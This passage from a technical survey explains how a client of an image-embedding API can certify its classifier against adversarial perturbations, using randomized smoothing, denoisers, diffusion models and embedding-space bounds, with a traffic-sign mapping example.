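| 1,000 | 88% | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| 100 | 52% | 55% | 44% | 61% |

Seferis and colleagues say that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples commonly causes a loss of about 20%. Their measurements support this for a tenfold cut, but show a loss of around half for a hundredfold cut. The rule also holds well for the frozen encoder, where the losses are slightly smaller. Seferis and colleagues suggest models behind APIs as a natural use for small samples, because a client could then certify each query it handles.

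A fixed N still uses more queries than some pictures need and too few for others. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the number of copies separately for each picture while limiting the loss of radius. This made certification more than three times as fast on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, but reduced the radius by 0.05.

The savings can be much greater if the client does not need to know R itself. The mapping company accepts a label when the radius is at least 0.25, and it gains nothing from learning that the radius is 1.6. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.25 requires a vote share of 69%, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to prove that at α = 0.001. But the company doesn't know in advance which pictures will produce unanimous votes. It can't just recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stop once the bound passes 69%,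 because each extra check adds another chance of a false certificate.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which give a bound after every vote and keep the probability that any bound is ever wrong below α. One construction updates the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and allows an error probability of α / (k(k + 1)) at the k-th update. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the client continues. The client can also stop early with a refusal once an upper bound shows that the share is too low. Voráček proves that, up to a constant factor, no method can decide with fewer samples on average.

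For the mapping company, a picture with unanimous votes would fail the check after 16 votes, when the bound on the share is 54%, and pass after 32, when the bound is 72% and the radius is 0.30. It would need 32 queries, plus the few that choose the candidate, instead of 100,000. Pictures close to the threshold still need many queries. Distinguishing a true share of 70% from 69.1% takes more than 25,000 votes. An attacker could submit such pictures to run up the company's bill, so the company should also set a maximum number of votes, after which it abstains.

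Voráček also improves the bound for a fixed N. The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly loose because a count can take only whole-number values. Adding one random number to the calculation removes this slack and gives the tightest valid bound. The gain is small even for unanimous votes, where it is greatest. At N = 100,000, a typical draw raises the best radius from 1.91 to 1.92. The client must draw the random number only once and accept the result.

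### Predicting the vote from a single query

All these methods estimate each picture's vote from scratch. Park and colleagues try to use earlier pictures to help with later ones. They run ordinary smoothing on a set of training pictures, then train a surrogate network to predict the vote shares from the clean picture alone. In their experiments, they build the surrogate by retraining only the final part of the original classifier. A client could therefore copy the design by training a second head to predict the noisy vote shares from a clean embedding.

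Certification needs a lower bound on the vote share, but the surrogate only predicts the share, so Park and colleagues correct the prediction by conformal calibration. They take a fresh set of pictures, measure the votes on each one, and record how much the surrogate overstated the share. They then choose a margin that covers all but a small fraction of these errors. For a new picture, they subtract the margin from the predicted share and compute the radius as usual. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its error is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so it rarely exceeds the margin. This holds whatever the surrogate's quality, though a poor surrogate leads to a wide margin and small radii.

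The method uses one pass per picture instead of up to 10,000, and its certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's. But training requires a full set of noisy copies of every training picture, so the method saves passes overall only after certifying enough pictures, about 100,000 in Park and colleagues' experiments. A client with 5,000 training photographs would reach that point much sooner, though its surrogate would have less data to learn from.

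The guarantee applies only to pictures from the same source as the calibration set, and a picture that an attacker has altered to mislead the surrogate does not come from that source. The mapping company can therefore use the method to measure robustness on a clean test set, but not to screen uploads from strangers.

### Proxy certificates: a guarantee on average

The certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues are weaker, holding only on average, but they cover altered pictures. Their method replaces the expensive certificate with a simple test called the proxy. The client adds noise to one copy of the picture and approves the label if the classifier's score for it exceeds a threshold λ. The method keeps false approvals, where a perturbation has flipped the label, below a set share of all future pictures (5% in the main experiments).

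The threshold λ comes from a calibration set of a few hundred clean photographs, which need no labels. Suppose the mapping company uses 400 and wants protection at r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5. It runs the full smoothing certificate on each photograph. Those that pass cannot lead to a false approval, since no perturbation of size up to r changes their predicted label. For each of the others, the company adds noise to a single copy and records the score. It then lowers λ as far as it can while the proxy still approves very few of these uncertified photographs.

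The number of uncertified photographs the proxy may approve depends on the attacker. The company calibrates on clean photographs, but an attacker can raise the chance of approval. The smoothing theorem also limits this increase, because approval depends on a test on a noisy picture. A chance q of approval can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r / σ). To stay below 5% under attack, the company must calibrate to 1.6% on clean photographs. It also counts one extra failure to account for the future picture, so the proxy may approve five of the uncertified photographs in the set of 400. At r = 0.5, the corrected rate is 0.41%, and the proxy cannot approve anything if the set has fewer than 244 photographs.

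At deployment, the client still needs 50 noisy copies to get the smoothed label, and the certificate adds one more forward pass. That makes 51 passes per picture, compared with 2,000 for the smoothing certificate in the same experiments (50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate). Zargarbashi and colleagues report the following shares of ImageNet pictures certified at σ = 0.5, whether or not the label is correct.

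| Radius | Smoothing, 2,000 passes | Proxy, 51 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none |

The proxy can also act as a filter, with the full certificate run only on the pictures it rejects. At radius 0.14, this method needs 829 passes on average and approves 72.4% of pictures, slightly more than smoothing alone because some of the approvals are false. At radius 0.5, the proxy rejects three quarters of the pictures, and the average rises to 1,512 passes.

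With ordinary smoothing, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most one in a thousand for any photograph the company picks. The proxy limits false approvals only on average, to 5% of all pictures, so if it approves 56.1% of them, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false. The measured rate was lower, at 2.3% of all pictures. But errors can be concentrated in particular classes. On CIFAR10 at r = 0.12, where the clean rate had to stay below 3.0% overall, it reached 3.5% for trucks. For cats and deer, about 12% of approvals went to pictures without a full certificate. A rare type of traffic sign could have similarly high error rates that don't show up in the average.

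The promise also assumes that the attacker doesn't choose which clean pictures the system receives. A driver who wants to corrupt the map can choose to photograph a type of sign on which the proxy is unreliable. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses where a known rate of mistakes is tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the expensive certificate.

The comparison with 2,000 passes overstates the proxy's advantage at small radii. A radius of 0.14 requires a vote share of 61%, which 42 votes out of 50 are enough to prove at α = 0.001. In the same experiments, smoothing certified 54.7% of pictures at radius 0.5, which requires a proved share of at least 84%. Most of these pictures would get at least 42 votes out of 50, so ordinary smoothing with about 60 passes, ten of them to choose the candidate, would probably certify around half of the pictures at radius 0.14.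 That is close to the proxy's 56.1%, and each certificate would hold for its own picture. This estimate suggests that smoothing can work with an acceptable number of samples when the client needs only a small fixed radius, although Zargarbashi and colleagues conclude that it cannot.

### Small changes to every pixel

The ℓ2 norm suits attacks that concentrate on part of a picture better than attacks that change every value slightly. Researchers measure these small, widespread changes with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. If all d values change by t, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers such changes only up to R / √d per value.

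For the mapping company's photographs, √d is about 388. The largest radius that 100,000 queries can certify at σ = 0.5 is 1.91, which covers a change of 0.0049 per value, or one and a quarter brightness steps in an 8-bit image. A radius of 0.64 covers less than half a step per value. The smallest change in an 8-bit file is one full step, so a certificate with radius 0.64 gives no protection against an attacker who may alter every value.

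A better proof cannot raise this limit for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues' tightness result applies to every perturbation longer than R, including one that changes all values equally. Other noise does not help much either if the client draws it independently for each value. One possible classifier responds only to a picture's average brightness, and averaging reduces noise of standard deviation s to s / √d. If "stop" has 99% of the votes, brightening every value by about 2.3s / √d reduces its share to one half. A certificate that is valid for every possible encoder must be valid for this classifier too, so it cannot cover a larger change. With s = 0.5, the limit is about three quarters of a brightness step.

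The remaining option is to add more noise. To cover changes of eight brightness steps to every value, the company would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because a viewer can average it out over neighbouring pixels. Making a picture four times as wide and as tall also makes √d four times as large, so if σ can grow fourfold too, the limit per value stays the same. Heavier noise is usable only if the encoder can still recognise pictures through it, and the client cannot retrain the encoder to do so.

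## Denoising each noisy input before it is sent

A client that cannot retrain the encoder can still change the pictures the encoder receives. In denoised smoothing, the client adds noise to each copy of a picture as before, then removes as much of the noise as possible with a denoiser, a network that runs on the client's own machine. The client sends only the denoised copy to the provider.

### Why noise spoils the vote

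The smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) depends on p_A, the share of noisy copies of an input that receive the winning label. An encoder trained only on clean images may map noisy copies of a stop sign to features far from those of the clean image, in a different direction for each copy, so the head gives the copies different labels and p_A falls. At σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 when p_A is 90% and 0.03 when it is 55%.

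*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the damage on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. After smoothing, the ordinary ImageNet version labelled 12% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. The same architecture trained on noisy images reached 70% and 52%.

### Why the theorem still holds

Call the denoiser D. The client's smoothed classifier h now returns the most frequent value of

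g(f(D(x + ε))).

The smoothing theorem applies to any base classifier, including the chain of denoiser, encoder and head. The radius applies to the raw picture x because the client adds noise before denoising. If the client denoised first and then added noise, the certificate would cover a ball around the denoised picture D(x), and a small change to x might move D(x) a long way.

The denoiser only has to remove noise that the client added, whose type and strength are known. This is easier than removing the attacker's perturbation, which many earlier defences tried to do before stronger attacks defeated them. The proof uses only the vote shares, so it still holds if the denoiser leaves the perturbation in place. A bad denoiser leads to small radii or wrong labels, but not to false certificates.

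Denoising leaves the number of queries at one per noisy copy. It may also make uploads smaller, because a denoised picture compresses better than a noisy one.

### Two training objectives

Salman and colleagues train a separate denoiser for each noise level. The simpler of their two objectives is the mean squared error between the denoised picture and the original:

average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖₂².

This needs only clean, unlabeled pictures, which the mapping company has plenty of. But it treats all pixels alike, so an error in the sky counts as much as an equally large error in the digits of a speed limit.

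The stability objective uses the label that the classifier gives to the clean picture. It penalises the denoiser, through the usual cross-entropy loss, when the classifier gives that label a low probability on the denoised picture. The classifier stays fixed. The best results on ImageNet came from training with the squared error first and then fine-tuning for stability. The fine-tuned denoisers leave strange artefacts in the pictures, but they give higher certified accuracy than the denoisers whose output looks better.

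Training the denoiser for stability requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and computing that gradient requires the encoder's weights. When Salman and colleagues treated the target classifier as a black box, they trained the denoiser using surrogates, which are other classifiers whose weights they had. They then placed the denoiser in front of the target. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for ResNet-50.

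| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser trained on a surrogate | Denoiser trained through the target's weights | Target trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

Certified accuracy in this test is only two points lower without the target's weights, but the surrogates were ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, smaller members of the target's family. On CIFAR10, where the target was a ResNet-110 and the surrogates were up to 14 networks of various designs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 20% with surrogates and 41% with the target's weights. A client of an embedding service doesn't know what the service's encoder resembles. The client's best surrogate is probably an open encoder with a head that the client trains for the same task.

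### The test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tried the method on image-labelling services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and they used the top label as the prediction. They drew 100 random images from ImageNet's validation set and sent 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. They compared no denoiser, a denoiser trained with the squared error, and three denoisers fine-tuned for stability on ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

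Both kinds of denoiser raised certified accuracy on all four services. The fine-tuned ones generally did best, although none were trained using the services' own models. The comparison slightly favours them, because Salman and colleagues plotted the best of the three fine-tuned denoisers for each service.

The test used only 100 images, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points. It also used only 100 votes per image at σ = 0.25, which limits the radius to 0.375 even when every vote agrees, so no denoiser could have produced a certificate at 0.5. In a further test on Azure, 1,000 copies per image gave higher certified accuracy, as the theory predicts, because the maximum radius rises to about 0.62. The experiment shows that the whole procedure runs on a commercial service using only queries. The only extra step for an embedding service is that the client runs its head on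 each returned vector.

### Training the denoiser through queries

In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) object that surrogates require some knowledge of the target's type and function. They instead estimate the missing gradient from queries, a technique called zeroth-order optimisation.

Let z be the denoised picture, with d pixel values, and let ℓ(z) be the stability loss. The client owns the denoiser, so it can calculate how z depends on the denoiser's weights. It lacks only the gradient of ℓ with respect to z. To estimate it, the client picks q random directions u₁, …, u_q of length 1, moves the picture a small distance μ along each, and measures how much the loss changes:

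gradient ≈ (1/q) · Σ (d/μ) · (ℓ(z + μuᵢ) − ℓ(z)) · uᵢ.

The variance of this estimate grows in proportion to d/q, where d is the number of input values and q is the number of directions. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, and with 192 directions the estimate was too noisy to be of much use. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for a denoiser trained with true gradients.

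Zhang and colleagues therefore reduce d. They first train an autoencoder, which consists of one network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and another that expands the list back into an image. The client places the autoencoder between the denoiser and the service, then freezes the expanding network and treats it as part of the black box. The client now needs a gradient for only 192 numbers, so it can change each one in turn instead of trying random directions. This raised certified accuracy to 35.50%, which is higher than the result from true gradients without the autoencoder. Salman and colleagues had reached 20% with surrogates on the same dataset and architecture.

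The improvement is expensive because training takes 600 passes through 50,000 pictures with 192 queries per picture, or about 5.8 billion queries. At the price assumed earlier, $0.10 per thousand, that is $576,000, enough to certify more than 57,000 pictures with 100,000 copies each. Larger pictures raise the cost further. In a test on ten classes of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed each picture from 150,528 numbers to 1,152, so one pass through the 38,472 training pictures takes 44 million queries. Certified accuracy at 0.5 was 43.13%, compared with 68.87% for a denoiser trained with true gradients and no compression.

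Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, get better results from fewer queries by using a better denoiser. Their network shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size to preserve fine detail. With an autoencoder and only 20 queries per training image, it reached 39.01% on CIFAR10 at radius 0.5, and the total falls to 600 million queries, or $60,000. The exact figures warrant some caution because, at radius 0.75, the same method did better with 20 queries (30.23%) than with 192 (23.21%).

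With a real service, rounding in 8-bit files would cause a problem that these experiments avoid. Zhang and colleagues use a step μ of 0.005, which, spread over a CIFAR10 picture, changes a typical pixel value by about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels. The rounding error, which also spoils attempts to measure the encoder's slope, would be much larger than this change. The client would need larger steps, which make the estimate less accurate in a different way.

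### One step of a diffusion model

A client can avoid training a denoiser by downloading a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of every strength. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined such a model with an ordinary classifier without retraining either.

The two kinds of noise first have to match. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to the picture and leaves the picture itself unchanged. A diffusion model expects a picture that has also faded. At time step t of its schedule, its training input is

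x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n,

where n is noise of standard deviation 1 and α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. If the client multiplies its noisy picture by √α_t, the noise in it has variance α_tσ². This equals the expected 1 − α_t when

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

The client looks up the t that satisfies this equation, multiplies its noisy picture by √α_t, and gives the result to the model. The model returns n̂, its estimate of the noise, and the client solves the first equation for the clean picture:

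x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · n̂) / √α_t.

Diffusion models usually take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the 0 to 1 used here. Noise of σ = 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5 on the model's scale, which gives α_t = 0.8. A vote share of 90% yields a radius of 0.64 on that scale, which the client must halve to get 0.32 on its own. Forgetting to halve it would double every reported radius and make the certificates invalid.

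An image generator normally repeats the denoising step hundreds of times, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better here. The result is blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while repeated denoising adds sharp details that may not match it. For the mapping company, a driver's photo of a "30" could become a sharp "80".

Some of the accuracy lost by running the denoiser repeatedly comes from the fresh noise the sampler adds. With a sampler that adds none and runs the model 35 times per picture, a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures at σ = 0.5 rose from 64.0% to 73.0%. For a stronger classifier, the gain was only 1.5 points. The extra runs may be worthwhile for a remote client, because they take place on its own machine and each noisy copy still needs only one query.

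On ImageNet, one-step denoising gave a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, more than twice what Salman and colleagues achieved. Part of the gain comes from the classifier, a transformer with 305 million parameters that gets 88.6% of clean images right. But diffusion models are also better denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one model on CIFAR10 with only σ = 0.5 noise and another with the full range of noise strengths. When each model denoised images with σ = 0.5 noise, a classifier got 60.1% right using the first model and 72.3% using the second.

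The advantage disappears when the noise is heavy. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, while several networks trained for smoothing reached 20% or more. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the model fills in features of the wrong class when it has almost no signal.

The method can also be used on inputs other than images. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) uses the same one-step formula to denoise inputs to audio classifiers. This gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without a denoiser, except at small radii under the heavier noise.

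The main burden moves to the client's own hardware. The ImageNet diffusion model has 552 million parameters, and Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying an image takes 1.5 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. At that speed, 10,000 copies of one photograph take about four hours, while the queries cost a dollar at the assumed price. Stopping early therefore matters even more with a denoiser. The mapping company can stop after 32 copies of an easy photograph, which take 48 seconds.

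### What the denoiser leaves behind

The denoiser's estimate of the noise is never exact. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, work out what the error does to the picture. Substituting the formula for x_t into the formula for x̂ gives

x̂ = x + σ · (n − n̂).

The encoder receives the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate, so the effect of a given error grows with σ. On 3,000 CIFAR10 images, the distance between the clean and denoised images grew steadily with the noise. The encoder therefore works on images unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

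Carlini and colleagues had already reduced the problem by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on denoised pictures that are especially hard for it to classify. For each training picture, they draw random noise, calculate which direction of change in the noise would most increase the classifier's error after denoising, and take one small step in that direction. They then train the classifier to label the resulting denoised picture correctly. The certificate still uses ordinary random noise, so the theorem applies unchanged.

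On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 62% with the original classifier, 68% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 74% after fine-tuning on the worst denoised images. These figures come from only 100 test images, so each gain amounts to six images. The order was the same on 500 CIFAR10 images, with accuracies of 45.2%, 57.0% and 62.8%.

Hedayatnia and colleagues also report that the ACR on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 rose from 1.250 to 1.311 and then 1.367. These averages must leave out misclassified images. The original classifier was right on 73% of images, and no radius can exceed 1.60 with 10,000 copies, so an average that counted errors as zero could be at most 1.17. Multiplying each figure by the corresponding accuracy gives about 0.91, 1.00 and 1.08, which can be compared with the other ACR figures above.

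A remote client can't apply this remedy as it stands. Finding the worst noise requires gradients through the whole classifier, and the fine-tuning changes the classifier's weights, most of which belong to the provider. The client can retrain only the head, which takes as many queries as noisy training without a denoiser, or 125,000 for the mapping company. The company could approximate the search for the worst noise by sending four denoised copies of each photograph in every pass and training on the copy that gives the head the highest loss. This would take 500,000 queries and cost $50.

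Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Hedayatnia and colleagues measured what retraining the head alone would recover. It can't recover everything, because no head can separate a badly denoised "30" from a badly denoised "80" if the encoder maps both to the same embedding. The client owns the denoiser, though, and could fine-tune it for stability on a surrogate. Hedayatnia and colleagues expect the stability objective to suit diffusion models better than squared error, but they retrained the classifier instead because retraining a diffusion model takes a lot of compute.

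### Which ImageNet results a client could reproduce

*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compares several of the strongest methods on ImageNet. DiffSmooth denoises each noisy copy, makes new copies of the result by adding a second, local round of noise, and takes a vote over those too. DMAE trains the encoder from the start to reconstruct pictures from noisy and partly hidden versions. Deng and colleagues' own method freezes the encoder's original weights and trains small additional modules, called adapters, to compensate for the noise. The table also includes the results of Hedayatnia and colleagues, which are less precise because they come from only 100 test images.

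| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Access to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step diffusion | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% | queries |
| Large transformer trained on noise | 70.2% | 51.8% | 32.0% | 17.0% | weights |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2% | 63.2% | 37.6% | 24.8% | queries, but see below |
| DMAE, large transformer | 73.6% | 64.6% | 41.5% | 27.5% | weights |
| Adapters, large transformer | 75.4% | 65.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% | weights |
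| Fine-tuning on the worst noise | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | weights |

One-step diffusion is the only method in the table that a client clearly has enough access to copy. To match its 71.1%, the provider's encoder and the client's head together would have to be about as accurate on clean and denoised images as the transformer Carlini and colleagues used, which had all its weights trained for ImageNet.

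A client could also run DiffSmooth through an API, but each noisy copy would require several queries. DiffSmooth's second round of noise would also make the encoder's inputs noisy again. In the CIFAR10 comparison by Deng and colleagues, DiffSmooth used classifiers already trained to tolerate noise, so a client with an ordinary encoder might not reach the 77.2%.

The adapter that Deng and colleagues used on ImageNet modifies the layers of a transformer, so it requires access to the encoder's weights, which they state is true of adapters in general. In their CIFAR10 version for convolutional networks, however, a separate small network processes the same noisy picture, and the head receives the sum of its output and the frozen encoder's embedding. Training this small network requires no gradient through the encoder, so a client could do it using only the returned embeddings. Deng and colleagues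 tested this version only with encoders already trained on noise, so it is unclear how much it would add to an ordinary commercial encoder.

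## Certifying the head alone, in the space of embeddings

Smoothing through the API takes so many queries because it treats the encoder and the head as a single black box. But the client knows every weight of its own head, so it can apply any white-box method to the head, with the embedding as input. This gives the feature radius R_F, the distance the embedding can move without changing the label. The client sends one query to fetch the embedding and computes the rest locally.

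### Linear heads

A linear head gives each label k the score s_k = w_k · e + b_k, where e is the embedding, w_k is the label's list of weights and b_k is its offset. Let y be the winning label. If the embedding moves by Δ, the lead of y over a rival k changes by (w_y − w_k) · Δ. The most damaging move of a given length points directly against w_y − w_k, and it shrinks the lead by ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ per unit of distance. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the distance at which k draws level, and the nearest rival determines the radius:

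R_F = minimum over k ≠ y of (s_y − s_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖₂.

Take a head with three labels, no offsets and an embedding of only two numbers, (1, 0).

| Label | Weights | Score | Lead of "stop" | Length of weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | (2, 1) | 2.0 | – | – | – |
| give way | (1.6, 0.7) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| speed limit | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The feature radius is 0.6. "Give way" has the second-highest score, but the boundary with "speed limit" is closer because its weights differ more from those of "stop". The client therefore has to check every rival. The radius is exact because moving the embedding by 0.6, to (0.64, −0.48), gives "stop" and "speed limit" the same score of 0.8.

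As in bound propagation, the client must subtract one score from the other before it looks for the worst move. If it bounded each score separately, the score for "give way" would appear to equal the leading score after a move of only 0.10. For the mapping company's ten types of sign, the correct calculation takes nine divisions per photograph.

### Cosine and prototype heads

Some heads store one reference vector, or prototype, for each label and choose the label whose prototype points in the direction closest to that of the embedding. Let z be the embedding scaled to length 1, and let t_k be the prototypes, also of length 1. The score a_k = z · t_k is then the cosine of the angle between the two. This is a linear head without offsets, so the formula above applies. If ρ = t_y · t_k is the similarity of two prototypes, then ‖t_y − t_k‖₂² = 2(1 − ρ), and the distance from z to the boundary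 between them is

d = (a_y − a_k) / √(2(1 − ρ)).

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, express the same limit as an angle. They consider a system that matches an image to the closest of several texts, and ask how similar z can be to a unit vector on the boundary. To find the closest such vector, they project z onto the boundary and stretch the result back to length 1. Its cosine similarity to z is

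γ = √(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

The fraction under the root is d², so γ = √(1 − d²). If θ is the angle between z and the boundary, then d = sin θ and γ = cos θ. With scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and a prototype similarity of 0.5, d is 0.3, γ is 0.954 and θ is about 17.5 degrees. With several rivals, the client takes the smallest d or, equivalently, the largest γ.

If the provider's embeddings don't have length 1, the client multiplies d by the length of the original embedding. Scaling a vector doesn't change which prototype it is closest to in direction, so an embedding of length 20 can move by 6 in this example before it reaches the boundary.

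### Heads with hidden layers

A head with hidden layers no longer has flat boundaries, and exact radii take a lot of computation. The bound that takes the least computation multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A ReLU never increases a distance, so each hidden layer stretches a change by at most the spectral norm of its weights, the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector. The client computes the linear formula for the last layer and divides by the product of the other layers' spectral norms. If the three-label head above were the last layer of a network whose two hidden layers had norms of 1.5 and 2, the feature radius would be at least 0.6 / 3 = 0.2.

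*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that bound propagation can be loose for ℓ2 perturbations, even though it follows the actual embedding through the head. The usual methods bound each neuron separately, which amounts to replacing the ball of possible changes with the box around it. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

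Suppose the inputs to 256 ReLUs form a vector in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 around zero, and the next layer adds up the outputs. Any one input can reach 1, but they can't all do so together, and the sum can never exceed 16. CROWN bounds each neuron separately with straight lines, which gives a limit of 136. Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of these lines but recalculate their intercepts for the ball, using one additional parameter per layer. Their limit here is exactly 16.

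They also tested several methods on a handwritten-digit classifier about the size of a client's head, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 90,000 parameters. The table shows the share of 200 test images that each method proved correct and stable at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

| Method | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN (CROWN with tuned slopes) | 1.5% | 1.2 s |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 29% | negligible |
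| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% | 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN (adds branch and bound) | 36% | 302 s |
| GCP-CROWN (adds further constraints) | 41% | 173 s |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 53% | 0.3 h |

Semidefinite relaxation tracks how the neurons vary together, and its running time grows with roughly the cube of their number. It is too slow for most networks, but a head is small enough for it to be practical. Attacks showed that no method could prove more than 54% of the pictures robust, and the slowest method came close to that limit. SDP-CROWN is clearly better for larger convolutional networks, but a client with a small head and few pictures may do better with the slower tools.

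The 29% for the Lipschitz product depends on how Chiu and colleagues trained the network. They penalised large spectral norms, and the network classified only 79% of the digits correctly. A client can train its head the same way, but a head trained only for accuracy would probably get a much smaller radius from this bound.

### Adding noise to the embedding

The client can also smooth the head. It fetches the embedding once and adds the noise to that instead of to the picture, so the smoothing formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a feature radius. The N noisy evaluations run locally and need no further queries. Noisy training needs no extra queries either, because the client can add new noise to the stored embeddings in every pass. The mapping company would need 5,000 queries for its training photographs instead of 125,000.

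A head with 1,024 inputs, ten labels and two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 330,000 weights. Running it 100,000 times takes about 33 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second. The client can therefore use a large N, but it has to choose σ to suit the scale of the embeddings.

Smoothing doesn't help a linear head. The winner's share can't exceed Φ(R_F / σ), where R_F is the exact radius, so the theorem gives a radius of at most R_F, which the client could have computed directly. Smoothing can help heads with hidden layers. Qu and colleagues compared it with CROWN on heads with two hidden layers, using the provider's help to convert each feature radius into an input radius. With an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures, the ACR on CIFAR10 was 0.171 for smoothing and 0.138 for CROWN. On STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes, it was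 0.143 for smoothing and 0.090 for CROWN. With an encoder trained on labelled pictures, the two methods were almost level on CIFAR10, at 0.172 for smoothing and 0.174 for CROWN.

Smoothing generally gives larger radii, which Qu and colleagues attribute to its probabilistic guarantee. The guarantee is unlikely to be the main reason, since making the error probability a thousand times smaller reduces the radii only slightly. The comparison also favoured smoothing, because the smoothed heads were trained with noise and had the best of five noise levels, while CROWN certified heads trained without any method that makes verification easier. Qu and colleagues' formula for CROWN also bounds each score separately, which reduced the radius from 0.6 to 0.10 in the linear example.

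### Convex heads for one sensitive label

In some applications, only one kind of error benefits an attacker. A spammer, for example, wants a filter to pass spam as ordinary mail. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a classifier for such cases. It computes features φ(x) with a known Lipschitz constant, passes them to a convex function g, and assigns the sensitive label (in this example, spam) when g is positive.

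A convex function curves upwards, so it never falls below any of its tangent planes. Let ∇g(e) be the gradient of g at the embedding e. Then for every displacement Δ,

g(e + Δ) ≥ g(e) + ∇g(e) · Δ ≥ g(e) − ‖∇g(e)‖₂ · ‖Δ‖₂.

The right-hand side stays positive as long as Δ is shorter than

R_F = g(e) / ‖∇g(e)‖₂.

Dividing R_F, the certified radius in embedding space, by the Lipschitz constant of φ gives the certified radius in input space. Pfrommer and colleagues use simple feature maps whose constants are easy to calculate. If φ is a provider's encoder, the client knows R_F but not the Lipschitz constant, so it cannot calculate the input radius.

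The function g(e) = e² − 1, where the embedding e is a single number, shows why the method certifies only one label. At e = 3, g is 8 and its slope is 6, so the feature radius is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the certificate is valid but not exact. At e = 0, g is −1 and the classifier assigns the other label. The tangent is still a lower bound on g, but the client needs an upper bound to show that g stays negative.

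Pfrommer and colleagues make a neural network convex by using ReLUs and forbidding negative weights on the outputs of earlier layers. Certification takes one forward and one backward pass. For telling cats from dogs in CIFAR10, this took 0.0018 seconds per picture, compared with 5.8 seconds for Gaussian smoothing and 9.1 seconds for α,β-CROWN to check a single radius. The ℓ2 radii were comparable to those of other methods but not the largest.

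The restriction on the weights can reduce accuracy. Without a feature map, the cats-and-dogs network fitted only 73.4% of its training pictures, although Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network could fit them all. Accuracy may fall less on the embeddings of a good encoder. Every linear function is convex, so a convex head can separate the sensitive label from the rest at least as well as a linear one.

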